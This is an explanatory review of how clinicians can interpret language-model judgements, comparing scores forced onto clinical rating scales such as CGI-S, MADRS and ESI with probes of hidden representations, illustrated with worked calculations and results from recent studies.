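# Clinical Rating Scales and Probes of Hidden Representations as Ways to Make Language Models Interpretable to Clinicians

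## What are the two approaches, and what could "interpretable" mean to a clinician?

A large language model is a computer program that computes which words are likely to follow the text it receives. Hospitals and researchers increasingly use such models to read clinical notes, estimate how ill a patient is and suggest how soon that patient needs care. Each judgement comes from a calculation involving billions of numbers, which a clinician cannot follow. Researchers have tried two ways to make these judgements easier to understand. One is to require the model to answer on a rating scale that clinicians already use. The other is to leave the model's wording free and estimate a clinical quantity, such as how ill the patient is, from the numbers the model computes while producing its answer.

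A psychiatrist's note describes an imaginary patient with depression who has felt low almost every day for two months, still goes to work but only with great effort, and has had thoughts of suicide but wants to live. A researcher asks a model to rate the note on the Clinical Global Impression–Severity scale (CGI-S), which runs from 1 to 7, and the model prints "4", the level psychiatrists call "moderately ill". *Transdiagnostic Clinical Global Impression Scoring for Routine Clinical Settings* (Dunlop, Gray and Rapaport, 2017) gives a description of that level that fits this note well: symptoms on nearly all days, substantial but bearable distress, functioning that slips or is kept up only through effort, and possibly suicidal thoughts alongside a wish to live.

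Suppose the same model writes a free-form paragraph about the patient instead. The researcher copies the model's internal numbers for the note and feeds them to a probe, a small separate model trained on other notes that psychiatrists had rated. The probe returns 3.8. Although the two scores are close, the printed "4" is the score the model stated, while the 3.8 is the probe's estimate of what a psychiatrist would have written. The model may not have used the information behind that estimate.

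### What a language model computes

Before a model processes a note, software splits the text into tokens, which are common words, fragments of rarer words, digits and punctuation marks. Each token is converted into a list of numbers, which passes through a series of layers. In models that write text, each layer recalculates every token's list to take account of the tokens before it, so the list for "low" after "mood was" differs from the list for "low" after "blood pressure was". The list for a piece of text at a given layer is its hidden representation. Papers also call this a "hidden state" or "activation".

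*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B on clinical triage. The model has 28 layers, and each hidden representation contains 3,584 numbers. The 400 patient vignettes came to 62,662 tokens, or about 157 per vignette. Even this small model therefore produces about 16 million unlabeled numbers for a single short case.

To begin its answer, the model uses the hidden representation at the decision token, the last position in the prompt, to compute a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. Softmax turns these scores into output probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each score, then dividing each result by the sum of them all. If the vocabulary contained only "3", "4" and "5", with raw scores of 2, 3 and 1, their probabilities would be 24%, 67% and 9%. A model that always picks the most probable token would print "4",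 and a clinician who saw only that output would not know that "3" had a probability of 24%. These percentages describe what the model is likely to print, and a separate check is needed to determine whether 67% is also a fair estimate of the chance that the patient is moderately ill.

### The scales

A clinician-defined scale is a fixed, ordered set of levels whose meanings clinicians have written down. Five such scales recur in research on language models.

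| Scale | What it grades | Levels | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CGI-S | Overall severity of a psychiatric illness | 1 to 7 | 7 is most ill |
| Montgomery–Åsberg Depression Rating Scale (MADRS) | Ten symptoms of depression | 0 to 6 per symptom, 0 to 60 in total | Higher is worse |
| Emergency Severity Index (ESI) | Urgency on arrival at an emergency department | 1 to 5 | 1 is most urgent |
| Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale | Suicidal thoughts, with suicidal behaviour recorded separately | 1 to 5 for thoughts | 5 is most severe |
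| Four-tier care recommendation | How soon a person should seek care | A to D | D is most urgent |

The CGI-S and the ESI run in opposite directions, so a score of 1 describes a healthy person on the CGI-S but someone who needs immediate life-saving treatment on the ESI.

Scales also vary in how fully they define each level. The original CGI-S gave each level little more than a name, and raters were told to draw on their total experience with similar patients. Dunlop and colleagues thought these thin definitions contributed to unreliable scoring. They asked 24 clinical-trial investigators what they weigh when choosing a level and found that symptom severity came first, followed by the patient's functioning. They used these findings to write fuller descriptions but had not yet tested how consistently clinicians would apply them.

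The MADRS is more detailed. Its makers started with 65 items, kept the 17 most frequent in a Swedish sample, then narrowed those to the ten most sensitive, according to the trial protocol *The Ketamine Trial for Acute Suicidality (KETA)*. Each symptom is scored from 0 to 6, but only 0, 2, 4 and 6 have definitions. The clinician decides whether the patient matches one of these or falls between two, so a 3 means only that the symptom is more severe than a 2 and less severe than a 4, according to another protocol, *Anti-inflammatory treatment of depression*. A total score of 7 to 19 is usually considered mild, 20 to 34 moderate, and 35 or more severe, according to *Baseline monocyte count predicts symptom improvement during intravenous ketamine therapy*.

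In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) wrote the ESI's procedure for assigning levels into the prompts for the models they tested. A patient who needs an immediate life-saving intervention gets level 1. One who is in a high-risk situation, is confused or has severe pain gets level 2. For everyone else, the nurse predicts how many kinds of resources the visit will require, such as laboratory tests, a scan or intravenous fluids. None means level 5, one means level 4, and two or more mean level 3. A vital sign in the danger zone for the patient's age raises a level 3 patient to level 2.

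The Columbia scale's levels for suicidal thoughts run from a wish to be dead, at 1, to active thoughts with a specific plan and intent to act, at 5. The four-tier recommendation is for patients at home: A is to monitor the problem there, B is to see a doctor within a few weeks, C is to see one within 24 to 48 hours, and D is to go to an emergency department now. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) reran a published test of chatbots that uses these tiers. For 24 of the test's 60 cases, the reference answer is a pair of neighbouring tiers, such as C or D. Under-triage means assigning a less urgent tier than the reference allows.

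### How researchers score the scorers

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a method catches. In the test by Basu and colleagues, Qwen 2.5 7B flagged 65 of the 144 dangerous vignettes, a sensitivity of 45%. AUROC is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe on the same model's hidden representations reached an AUROC of 0.982. Basu and colleagues subtract the sensitivity from the AUROC and report a gap of 53 percentage points, but this mixes two kinds of quantity, because sensitivity depends on the threshold chosen for flagging a case and AUROC does not.

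Weighted kappa measures how well two raters agree on an ordered scale, correcting for chance agreement and penalising larger disagreements more. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the total penalty for the raters' disagreements to the total expected if each rater assigned levels at random in their usual proportions. In the common quadratic version, the penalty is the square of the distance between the two levels, so confusing ESI 1 with ESI 5 carries sixteen times the penalty of confusing ESI 1 with ESI 2.

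Kappa values between 0.6 and 0.8 conventionally count as substantial agreement, but raters can still differ slightly on many cases. In *Measuring Depression Severity With Clinical Global Impression–Severity Scale Scores From Clinical Notes* (2026), three psychiatrists rated 77 notes on the CGI-S. Weighted kappas between pairs were 0.77 to 0.78, yet all three psychiatrists chose the same level for only 22 notes.

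### Three meanings of "interpretable"

In *Towards Reducing Diagnostic Errors with Interpretable Risk Prediction*, McInerney, Dickinson and colleagues (2024) called interpretability "a famously ambiguous term" but defined it in their own work as an explicit measure of how much each piece of evidence contributed to the output. Other papers use the word for methods that provide much less. The term can refer to at least three properties. First, the output may have a known meaning, so that a clinician understands what claim about the patient it represents. Second, the clinician may be able to inspect reasons for the output. Third, those reasons may be faithful, meaning that they actually produced the output.

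A score on a clinician-defined scale has a known meaning, but it doesn't show what led the model to give that score. One example is the Clock Drawing Test, in which a person draws a clock face and a rater grades it from 0 to 5. The prompt in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) briefly defines each grade and tells the model to return only the score, in a fixed format, with no explanation or reasoning. A clinician who receives a "2" knows that it means a moderately distorted clock, but cannot tell whether the hands, the numerals or the outline lowered the grade. Karthikeyan K, Thirukovalluru and Carlson (2025) likewise argue in *Additive Large Language Models for Semi-Structured Text* that a bare "high-risk" label is of little use if nobody can see which factors shaped it, or by how much.

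A clinician could ask the model for its reasons, but these may not be faithful, because a model's written reasoning can leave out the features that drove its answer. Explanations that software computes afterwards have a similar weakness. Karthikeyan K and colleagues cite work in which deleting the words that such an explanation marked as important frequently left the model's prediction unchanged. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes models whose whole mechanism is visible, such as a short set of rules, from explanations added afterwards, which can help explain a single prediction but do not constrain how the model behaves.

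Some scales provide a partial explanation for their ratings. A MADRS total is the sum of its item scores, so those scores explain the total completely and faithfully, but the reason for each item score remains unclear.

Each ESI level follows from written steps, which makes the scale look even more promising, but a model can output a level without following them. Srirag and colleagues gave six models conversations between a triage nurse and a patient, with parts deleted. Removing the first four turns, where the patient states the main complaint, shifted the models' agreement with the correct levels, and the shift persisted as the conversation went on. Removing parts of the later conversation, which contains much of the history and vital signs that the procedure requires, changed almost nothing. A "3" from such a model still means "two or more resources, no dangerous vital sign", but it is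 poor evidence that the model counted resources.

A probe reads the model's hidden representations, where the causes of the answer must lie, but it is hard to translate into clinical terms. Clinicians can understand an output such as "3.8" because clinicians supplied the labels used to train the probe, but the probe itself is thousands of weights on unnamed numbers. Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026) favour looking inside models, yet in *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* they treat a plain probe as a non-interpretable baseline for comparison. They add that a probe cannot distinguish what a model encodes from what it uses, and that the information it finds may have no effect on the answer.

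A sparse autoencoder breaks a hidden representation into smaller pieces by rewriting it as a few active features out of many, but somebody then has to name those features. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) reports how clinicians rated names proposed by a language model for features of a model that processed hospital measurements over time rather than text. Four clinicians, each with at least ten years' experience, rated 30 names from 1 (completely wrong) to 5 (accurate and clinically meaningful). Their average ratings were high, from 4.07 to 4.40, but weighted kappa, a measure of agreement, was only 0.11 to 0.47 between pairs of raters. This is partly because kappa tends to fall when nearly everyone gives a 4 or a 5, and the typical difference between two raters was under one point. Even so, the clinicians approved of the names in general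 but did not agree very well on which ones were good.

### The claim and the case against it

Weber, Deperrois and colleagues (2025) argue for familiar scales in *Using a fine-tuned large language model for symptom-based depression evaluation*. They adapted a German language model to score MADRS items from interview transcripts. The model is of an older, smaller type that returns a number instead of writing text. It scored nine of the ten items, leaving out apparent sadness, which a rater has to see. They argue that this design mirrors psychiatric practice and makes the outputs more clinically interpretable, and that mapping outputs onto a validated instrument makes the system more transparent.

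This argument has considerable merit. A psychiatrist can rate the same interview, compare the two sets of scores item by item, and follow suicidal thoughts or sleep over several months without knowing about hidden representations. But the argument shows only that the scores have a known meaning, in the sense used above. It doesn't show why an item received its score, although the word "transparent" can suggest that it does.

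Vaidyanathan and colleagues take the opposing view. They argue that a model's output does not faithfully reflect its computation. A model can encode the correct answer internally while writing a wrong one, and its hidden representations can contain a bias that does not appear in the text. They conclude that when a model is used as a medical device, evaluating its internals is as necessary as evaluating its answers. This claim is about faithfulness, and much of it is compatible with what Weber and colleagues say about meaning. The two positions conflict over auditing, the planned checking of outputs for errors and patterns in those errors, because an auditor who sees only the stated scores will miss whatever they leave out.

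*The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) directly compares the two approaches on a clinical task. In the study, 22 models graded the strength of the evidence behind medical claims on a four-level scale. Their stated grades were no better than chance, while a probe on the hidden representation of each claim's final token recovered the grade with a median AUROC of 0.72. This result favours probing, but the signal came largely from the wording of the claims and did not transfer to other topics or grading systems. Such a probe may detect little that a simple analysis of the claim's words would miss.

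## How is a language model made to answer on a clinical scale?

Researchers can get a rating from a model in several ways, some of which constrain its answer more than others. The least restrictive is to ask for the rating in a prompt. In *LLAMADRS*, Kebe, Girard and colleagues (2026) asked 25 openly available models to score 541 interviews with psychiatric inpatients on the MADRS. Trained raters had already scored the same interviews. The prompt for "reported sadness" describes the symptom and then its levels: 0 is occasional sadness that suits the circumstances, 2 is low mood that lifts easily, 4 is pervasive gloom that events can still influence, and 6 is unvarying misery. Seven scored examples follow, one for each level from 0 to 6. The model must return a rating, an explanation of two or three sentences, and the line numbers of the remarks that support it.

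The written descriptions help somewhat. With the full prompt, the 80-billion-parameter model Qwen 3 Next gave scores that differed from the rater's by an average of 0.88 points per item. The error rose to 0.98 without the descriptions and to 1.15 without the descriptions or examples. Removing both had less effect on a version of the model that writes out its reasoning before answering, whose error rose from 0.89 to 0.97.

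The nine models that answer directly always returned a usable score, but several reasoning models reached their length limit before giving a rating. The worst of them gave no usable total for about 176 of the 541 interviews.

The cited line numbers are the most useful part of the model's output, because a clinician can look them up in the transcript and check whether the patient really spoke of despair and whether those lines support the rating. This check can't show that the lines produced the rating, for the reasons given earlier about written explanations.

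### Restricted decoding

Software can guarantee a valid level by stepping in just before the model prints a token. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) describes the mechanism, a mask that gives zero probability to every token the rules forbid. On a scale from 1 to 5, only the five digits survive. Their probabilities no longer add up to 1, so the software renormalises them:

q(k) = p(k) / [p(1) + p(2) + p(3) + p(4) + p(5)]

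Here p(k) is the model's original probability for the token of level k, and q(k) is that level's share of the total probability of the allowed tokens. Suppose the model gives the five digits probabilities of 0.04, 0.12, 0.32, 0.28 and 0.04, and the other 0.20 goes to words such as "The" or "Level". Dividing each digit's probability by their sum, 0.80, gives 0.05, 0.15, 0.40, 0.35 and 0.05.

The denominator, which is the total probability of the digits before renormalisation, is worth recording. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) calls it the feasible mass and points out that restriction substantially changes the probabilities when it is far below 1. If the digits had held only 0.008 of the probability in total, in the same proportions, the renormalised shares would be the same, but without the restriction the model would very probably have written something other than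 a digit.

Clinical studies that report how much probability models give to the permitted answers have mostly found it high. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) had models label patients HIGH or LOW risk and added together the probabilities of spelling variants such as "HIGH" and "high". The two labels together received at least 0.999 of the probability on average in every model. Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, had 11 open models use 189 interviews to fill in the PHQ-8, a questionnaire on which patients rate eight depressive symptoms from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). The models' typical total probability on the permitted answers ranged from 0.89 to 1.00.

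Two-digit scores need more care because the token "1" may be a complete answer or the start of "14". For totals from 0 to 24, Lin's intended rule multiplies each number's probability by the chance that no further digit follows. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) describes the general problem that masking one token at a time differs from comparing complete valid answers, because the mask does not account for how likely each opening is to lead to a valid ending. Scales with single-digit levels, such as the ESI, avoid this problem.

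A mask guarantees only the form of the answer, so a masked model would return a valid ESI level even if the input were a shopping list rather than a description of a patient. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) found that restricting the final answer generally improves performance, all else being equal, but this doesn't show whether the restriction changes a clinical judgement.

### What the printed level leaves out

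Unlike a bare answer, restricted decoding gives the reader a probability for every level of the scale, such as each score from 1 to 5.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Printed level | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 3 | 3.20 |
| Patient B | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0 | 3 | 2.25 |

The expected score is the sum of each level multiplied by its probability:

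E = 1 × q(1) + 2 × q(2) + 3 × q(3) + 4 × q(4) + 5 × q(5)

For patient A this is 0.05 + 0.30 + 1.20 + 1.40 + 0.25 = 3.20, and for patient B it is 0.30 + 0.40 + 1.35 + 0.20 + 0 = 2.25. If the scale is the ESI, where 1 is most urgent, the model assigns half its probability to the two most urgent levels for patient B, compared with a fifth for patient A. Because the model prints 3 for both patients, a nurse who sees only the printed answers has no reason to look at B first.

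The expected score also loses information. For patient B it is 2.25, with the probability split mainly between level 3 and level 1. A model that gave 0.75 to level 2 and 0.25 to level 3 would have the same expected score, although those levels are adjacent. Averaging also treats every step on the scale as the same size, but the ESI does not establish that the step from 1 to 2 equals the step from 4 to 5. The full row of probabilities is more informative than either summary, as long as the reader remembers that it describes what the model is likely to print.

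In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that the expected score beat the most probable one in 92 of 120 comparisons, partly because the most probable score often produced ties. They tested models that judge the quality of other models' answers, which is not a clinical task. Switching to the expected score mattered less in Lin's depression data, where it changed the screening decision for a median of 4% of participants, whereas swapping one model for another changed it for 35%.

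Asking for an explanation first can remove much of this information. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write a brief explanation before scoring single answers, the average spread of its probabilities fell from 0.103 to 0.039 of the scale's length on one of their two tests. They attribute the narrowing to the model settling on one line of reasoning. A clinic that wants both an explanation and the original spread may therefore have to run the model twice.

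Some commercial providers restrict access to the probabilities too. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) reports that the interface for Gemini 2.5 Flash returned only the 20 most probable tokens at each position. When a rating was missing from that list, the researchers assigned it a nominal probability of 0.00001.

### Training on ratings

Unlike a mask, fine-tuning changes what the model treats as a "3". Researchers collect texts with known ratings, compare the model's output with each rating, and repeatedly adjust the model's weights to shrink the error. The German MADRS model of Weber and colleagues uses this method. So does *EmoTrack* (2026), which predicts a value between 0 and 3 for each PHQ-8 symptom from a counselling transcript and adds up the eight values.

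The meaning of such a score depends on who supplied the ratings. MADRS ratings come from a trained interviewer, while PHQ-8 answers come from patients, so a model trained on the PHQ-8 learns to predict how people describe themselves on a form. A fine-tuned model also learns the raters' habits, including any that depart from the written definitions. Its output is usually a number with no explanation, so the ratings it was trained on are the most informative thing to inspect. The important details are who made the ratings, on which patients, and how well the raters agreed.

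Ordinary training for categories treats every wrong level as equally wrong, which suits a clinical scale badly because its levels are ordered. In *SIGMA*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a PHQ-8 model with a penalty that grows with distance from the participant's answer. If a participant answered "not at all", the penalty for putting probability on "nearly every day" is three times the penalty for putting the same probability on "several days". The training also gives rare answers extra weight. Participants chose "not at all" most often for seven of the eight symptoms, so a model could otherwise do well by always predicting it.

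### An output layer for ordered levels

Tang and colleagues also built the order of the levels into the model itself. Their system is not a chatbot. It combines the transcript, sound and video of an interview into an estimate of underlying severity, θ, and its last layer converts θ into answers with a formula that psychologists use to analyse questionnaires:

P(score ≥ k) = σ(a × θ − b_k), for k = 1, 2 and 3

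The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability. Each symptom has three thresholds, b₁ < b₂ < b₃, and its own discrimination, *a*, which sets how sharply the answer responds to severity. Because the thresholds must rise, a score of at least 2 is never more probable than a score of at least 1.

Subtraction then gives the probability of each level. Suppose a participant's chances of scoring at least 1, 2 and 3 on a symptom are 0.74, 0.40 and 0.15. The four levels from 0 to 3 then have probabilities of 0.26, 0.34, 0.25 and 0.15, and the expected score is 1.29. The model adds eight such expected scores to get its total. Training sets the thresholds, so the step from "not at all" to "several days" may be larger or smaller than the next one.

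The fitted first threshold is −1.03 for feeling tired and 0.88 for psychomotor change (slowed or restless movement). At θ = 0, the formula gives a 74% chance of reporting at least some tiredness and a 29% chance of reporting any psychomotor change. Discrimination is highest for feelings of failure (1.48) and lowest for psychomotor change (1.00). Tang and colleagues attribute this ranking more to interviews than to depression, because people talk about failure, whereas a clinician normally has to see how someone moves.

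Making the layer readable did not reduce accuracy. When the researchers replaced it with eight separate classifiers, the average error in the total rose from 3.30 to 3.48 points out of 24. That difference is small for a test set of 56 people, but the layer had the lower error in every version of the model that used the transcript. The layer explains only the last step, not how the neural network gets θ from an interview. The labels were also participants' own PHQ-8 answers.

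### Scoring items and adding them up

Many scales add item scores into a total, so researchers can ask a model for either the total or the score on each item. Kebe and colleagues compared the two methods on the MADRS. In one arm, a model read the whole interview and stated a total from 0 to 60. In the other, it scored each of the ten items in a separate request, and ordinary software added the scores.

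Adding up the items was more accurate for all 25 models. The average error fell from 5.53 points to 3.80 for Qwen 2.5 72B and from 6.80 to 3.78 for GPT OSS 120B. It fell most for Qwen 3 30B, from 50.22 to 3.98. Kebe and colleagues treat an error below 6 points as clinically acceptable.

The two methods differ in more than arithmetic, though. For each item, the model saw only the relevant part of the interview and seven scored examples, but for the total it saw the full transcript and three examples. The researchers also gave every unusable total the maximum error of 60 points, which accounts for roughly 19 of Qwen 3 30B's 50 points. That penalty can't explain the result for Qwen 2.5 72B, which never returned an unusable answer, but the shorter excerpts and extra examples might explain part of it. The gain also nearly disappears if the clinic only wants to know who scores 20 or more. Qwen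 2.5 72B's F1, a measure that combines missed cases with false alarms, went from 0.86 to 0.87.

Lin found that when the models answered in digits, summed items and directly stated totals ranked participants equally well, with a median AUROC of 0.78 for both. But 8 of the 11 models gave higher scores when they summed items than when they stated a total, and switching methods changed the screening decision for a median of 24% of participants. A clinic that switches methods should therefore check its old cut-off before continuing to use it.

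The stronger argument for item scores is that they show a clinician details that the total hides. Two patients with a MADRS total of 24 may need different care if one of them scores 5 for suicidal thoughts, and a psychiatrist can dispute that 5 without rejecting the other scores. Still, an accurate total doesn't prove that the item scores are accurate. Qwen 2.5 72B's item scores were off by 0.74 points on average, which would add up to 7.4 points over ten items if every error went the same way. Its totals were off by only 3.80 points, so errors in opposite directions must often have cancelled out.

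Agreement among the items is not reassuring either. Lin found that raters whose eight item scores were more consistent with each other were no better at identifying people with a positive screen (correlation 0.02). A model can produce consistent scores by basing them all on one overall impression of the patient.

### Extracting facts and computing the score in code

When a scale depends mostly on facts that a note may state outright, such as age or a laboratory value, the model doesn't need to produce the score. In *Unknown is not normal*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) used models only to extract the inputs from the note, and ordinary code to apply the scoring rules. For each input a score requires, the model reports whether the note describes it as present, describes it as absent or doesn't mention it, and copies the shortest passage that supports the claim. If that passage doesn't appear word for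 word in the note, the code discards the claim and marks the input as unknown. The code then calculates every score that is still possible.

HEART, one of the six scores in the study, grades the risk of patients with chest pain. A total of 0 to 3 is low risk, 4 to 6 moderate, and 7 or more high. Troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood, contributes 0, 1 or 2 points. If a note documents everything except troponin and the documented findings add up to 2 points, the final score must be between 2 and 4. The patient could be at low or moderate risk, so the software prompts for the troponin result. If the findings add up to 0, the score can't exceed 2, so the patient is at low risk whatever the test shows and the software doesn't prompt for the result.

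MedCalc-Bench, the standard test of models on medical scores, counts whatever the note omits as normal. Vera Zúñiga measured the effect of this convention in 1,200 synthetic emergency cases, with Claude Haiku 4.5 reading the notes and a simulated clinician answering questions. Accuracy in assigning the risk category fell from 99.4% to 91.2%, and under-triage rose from 0.1% to 8.5% of patients. The errors tend to underestimate risk because a missing finding can add points only if somebody looks for it.

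The synthetic notes were tidier than real ones, and half of the cases were deliberately undetermined, so the rates in a hospital will differ. But real cases also lack information. Only 52% of 584 published case reports contained enough to determine the risk category, and only 13% did for HEART. Depression scoring involves the same choice. When Lin told models to rate unmentioned symptoms as absent, the median share of participants who screened positive dropped by 27 percentage points.

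Of these methods, extraction leaves the most complete record of how a score was reached. A clinician can read each input beside its quotation, see which inputs are unknown, and redo the sum by hand. The calculation is faithful by design, since readers can inspect the code that produced the score. The reading step is the least reliable, because a genuine quotation may not support the claim attached to it.

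Claude Opus 5.5 reached 99.6% accuracy working on its own as an agent that could question the clinician and run the calculator, so accuracy is not the reason to prefer this design. The method also suits some scales much better than others, because code can compare a blood pressure with a limit, but somebody still has to judge whether a patient's sadness is "pervasive".

### Choosing between two labels at a time

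A model can also place a patient on a scale without seeing the whole scale. *Large language models as synthetic clinical experts to inform longitudinal rare-disease modeling* (Schächter, Pechmann and colleagues, 2026) concerns spinal muscular atrophy, a rare disease that progressively weakens the muscles. To train another model, the researchers needed labels for many thousands of motor-function profiles, more than specialists could be expected to provide. Three of the labels are types of the disease: children with type 1 never sit without support, those with type 2 sit but don't walk, and those with type 3 usually walk for at least part of their lives. A fourth label covers children with the diagnosis whose movement still looks normal for their age.

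Each prompt gives the child's age, describes what the child can do, and offers two of the four labels. If neither fits, the model must pick the one closer in severity. The four labels make six pairs, and the researchers asked about each pair twice, reversing the order of the labels the second time. They relied on instructions here and did not use a mask.

This method is attractive because the model's answers can contradict each other. The labels are numbered 1 to 4. If the model prefers label *a* to a higher label *b*, its answer implies that the child's place on the scale is at or below the midpoint, (a + b) / 2. If it prefers *b*, the place is at or above the midpoint. A set of six answers is ordinally consistent when at least one label satisfies all six conditions. For example, a model that chooses type 1 over type 2 puts the child at 1.5 or below. If it also chooses type 3 over type 2,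 it puts the same child at 2.5 or above, so no label fits.

Random answers would pass this test only 9.4% of the time, because six two-way choices have 64 possible outcomes and only 6 are consistent. The smallest model, Qwen-3-0.6B, passed for 10.9% of profiles. Gemma-4-31B passed for 89.9%, and its answer stayed the same in 97.8% of pairs when the order of the labels changed. Its stated uncertainty also tended to be higher for the answers that did change, so its stated confidence was somewhat informative.

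A reader can see all twelve answers for a child, including which comparison broke the pattern, and can set contradictory cases aside for a specialist. Asking the model once for a level doesn't allow this kind of check. The check requires no ratings from clinicians, but it can't replace them. As Schächter and colleagues acknowledge, these checks cannot prove that a label is clinically correct, and a model that always places children one type too high would pass every one of them.

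## How closely do models' scores match clinicians' ratings?

Researchers check a model's scores against clinicians' ratings of the same notes, interviews or conversations. How close the match looks depends partly on how they count errors.

### Why accuracy misleads on an ordered scale

Accuracy is the share of scores that match the clinician's exactly, so a small error counts the same as a large one. Suppose two models rate five emergency department patients, one at each level of the ESI, where 1 is most urgent.

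| | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Patient 3 | Patient 4 | Patient 5 | Exact matches | Total penalty | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | | | |
| Model A | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 of 5 | 16 | 0.20 |
| Model B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 of 5 | 2 | 0.86 |

Model A has the higher accuracy, but it sends a patient who needs immediate life-saving treatment to the back of the queue. Weighted kappa penalizes larger errors more heavily. With the usual squared penalty, Model A's single error adds (5 − 1)² = 16. The penalty expected by chance is calculated by pairing each of the five correct levels with each of the model's five answers. The squared distances in those 25 pairs average 4, or 20 for five patients, so kappa is 1 − 16/20 = 0.20. Model B makes two errors, each with a penalty of 1. Its 25 pairs average 2.8, or 14 for five patients, so its kappa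 is 1 − 2/14 = 0.86.

Weighted kappa ignores whether a rating is too high or too low. Model B's two errors carry the same penalty, even though one delays life-saving treatment and the other only moves a minor case up the queue. Clinicians need to see how the model rated the patients at each level as well as the overall kappa.

Accuracy and kappa can also rank methods differently on real data. *Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026) compared methods of grading 516 posts from a Reddit forum about suicide on a four-level scale. A simple classifier based on word counts matched the psychiatrist's level on 56.8% of posts, and Llama 3.3 70B matched it on 49.4%. But Llama had the higher weighted kappa, 0.684 against 0.600, because it came within one level of the psychiatrist's rating on 92.8% of posts, compared with 83.3% for the classifier. Some of the classifier's accuracy came from never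 choosing "ideation", the rarest level, which covers passive thoughts of death.

### Depression ratings

*Measuring Depression Severity With Clinical Global Impression–Severity Scale Scores From Clinical Notes* compared two models' CGI-S scores for 77 notes with those of three psychiatrists, who also co-wrote the study. The notes came from routine care of patients with major depression at two Johns Hopkins hospitals. The psychiatrists first practised on 70 other notes and discussed the ten on which any two of them differed by at least two points. The models used the same written guide to the scale's levels as the psychiatrists.

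GPT-4o's weighted kappa with the psychiatrists' average rating was 0.85, compared with 0.70 for the open-weight model Llama-4. GPT-4o matched the average exactly on 46 notes, was off by one level on 30, and was off by more than one level on one note. Adding six scored examples to the prompt made no real difference.

When GPT-4o was wrong, it usually rated the patient as too ill, with 22 scores too high and 9 too low. The researchers read the mismatched notes and found that those scored too high often mentioned anxiety, a hospital admission, or one or two striking examination findings. Those scored too low tended to describe an unremarkable examination and say little about symptoms. Agreement was also higher for longer notes, with a kappa of 0.92 for notes of at least 1,007 words and 0.72 for shorter ones, so a clinic might want a person to check scores from brief notes.

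The psychiatrists in this study rated a colleague's notes without meeting the patients. The results therefore show that GPT-4o rates notes much as psychiatrists do, but not that its scores match those a psychiatrist would give in person.

For the MADRS, the evidence includes interviews that trained clinicians had rated. Weber and colleagues trained and tested their German model on 65 transcripts of real patients speaking German or Swiss German and 61 synthetic interviews, which they added to balance the range of scores. Its average error per item ranged from 0.7 points for inner tension to 1.0 for emotional numbness, close to the 0.88 points that Kebe and colleagues got with a prompted model on other patients.

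Depending on the item, 79% to 88% of the German model's scores fell within one point of the clinicians' scores. That is a generous tolerance on a scale from 0 to 6, since it usually accepts three of the seven scores. The trained model's error was 0.9 points lower than that of a method that always predicts the item's average score. This comparison is more useful than the 75% reduction in errors that Weber and colleagues report relative to the same model before training, because the untrained model defaulted to zero.

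The study may overstate how closely the model's scores match clinicians' ratings, for two reasons. Nearly half the interviews were synthetic, and synthetic speech may vary less than real speech. Some patients also gave more than one interview, and the researchers did not keep each patient's interviews together when they divided the data, so the same patient could appear in both the training and test sets.

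### Suicide risk

Patil, Tao and Gedhu (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Reasoning for Suicide Screening with the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale*, asked five models to grade 1,200 posts from the Reddit forum that Krishnan and colleagues later used. They converted the scale's six screening questions into a single score from 0 to 6, where 0 means the post is unrelated to suicide, 1 to 5 indicate increasingly serious suicidal thoughts, and 6 indicates an attempt or preparation for one. A team of psychologists and trained assessors set the reference score for each post by majority vote.

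The share of scores that exactly matched clinicians' ratings ranged from 60% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 73% for Claude 3 Sonnet, and weighted kappa ranged from 0.83 to 0.88. Most errors were off by one level. Models often confused level 3 (thinking about a method) with level 4 (having some intention to act), because people do not always state their intentions.

Krishnan and colleagues found weaker agreement in a study of newer models. A psychiatrist sorted posts into four levels based on the Columbia scale: "indicator" (the author shows no sign of personal risk), "ideation", "behaviour" and "attempt". When the prompt included the psychiatrist's definitions and the models gave no written rationale, their kappas ranged from 0.55 for Gemma 3n to 0.70 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Fable 5 is more capable than Haiku 4.5 but had a lower kappa of 0.66.

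Patil and colleagues kept only posts shorter than 128 words and used seven levels, so these lower figures do not mean that models got worse between 2025 and 2026. Kappa depends on the number of levels and on how the cases spread across them. It also depends heavily on the text being rated. When Krishnan and colleagues replaced the long, untidy posts with 405 single-sentence statements written by a clinician, the prompted models' kappas rose to between 0.80 and 0.90.

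OpenAI's moderation tool, which companies use to flag harmful content, made a different error by overstating the severity of many posts. When Krishnan and colleagues converted its numerical scores into the four levels, 69 of the 123 "behaviour" posts and 21 of the 54 "ideation" posts fell under "attempt". A service that relied on it would treat many people who need a prompt conversation as emergencies. The researchers chose the cut-offs by hand, so better ones might reduce the problem, but the tool's scores for neighbouring levels overlapped heavily.

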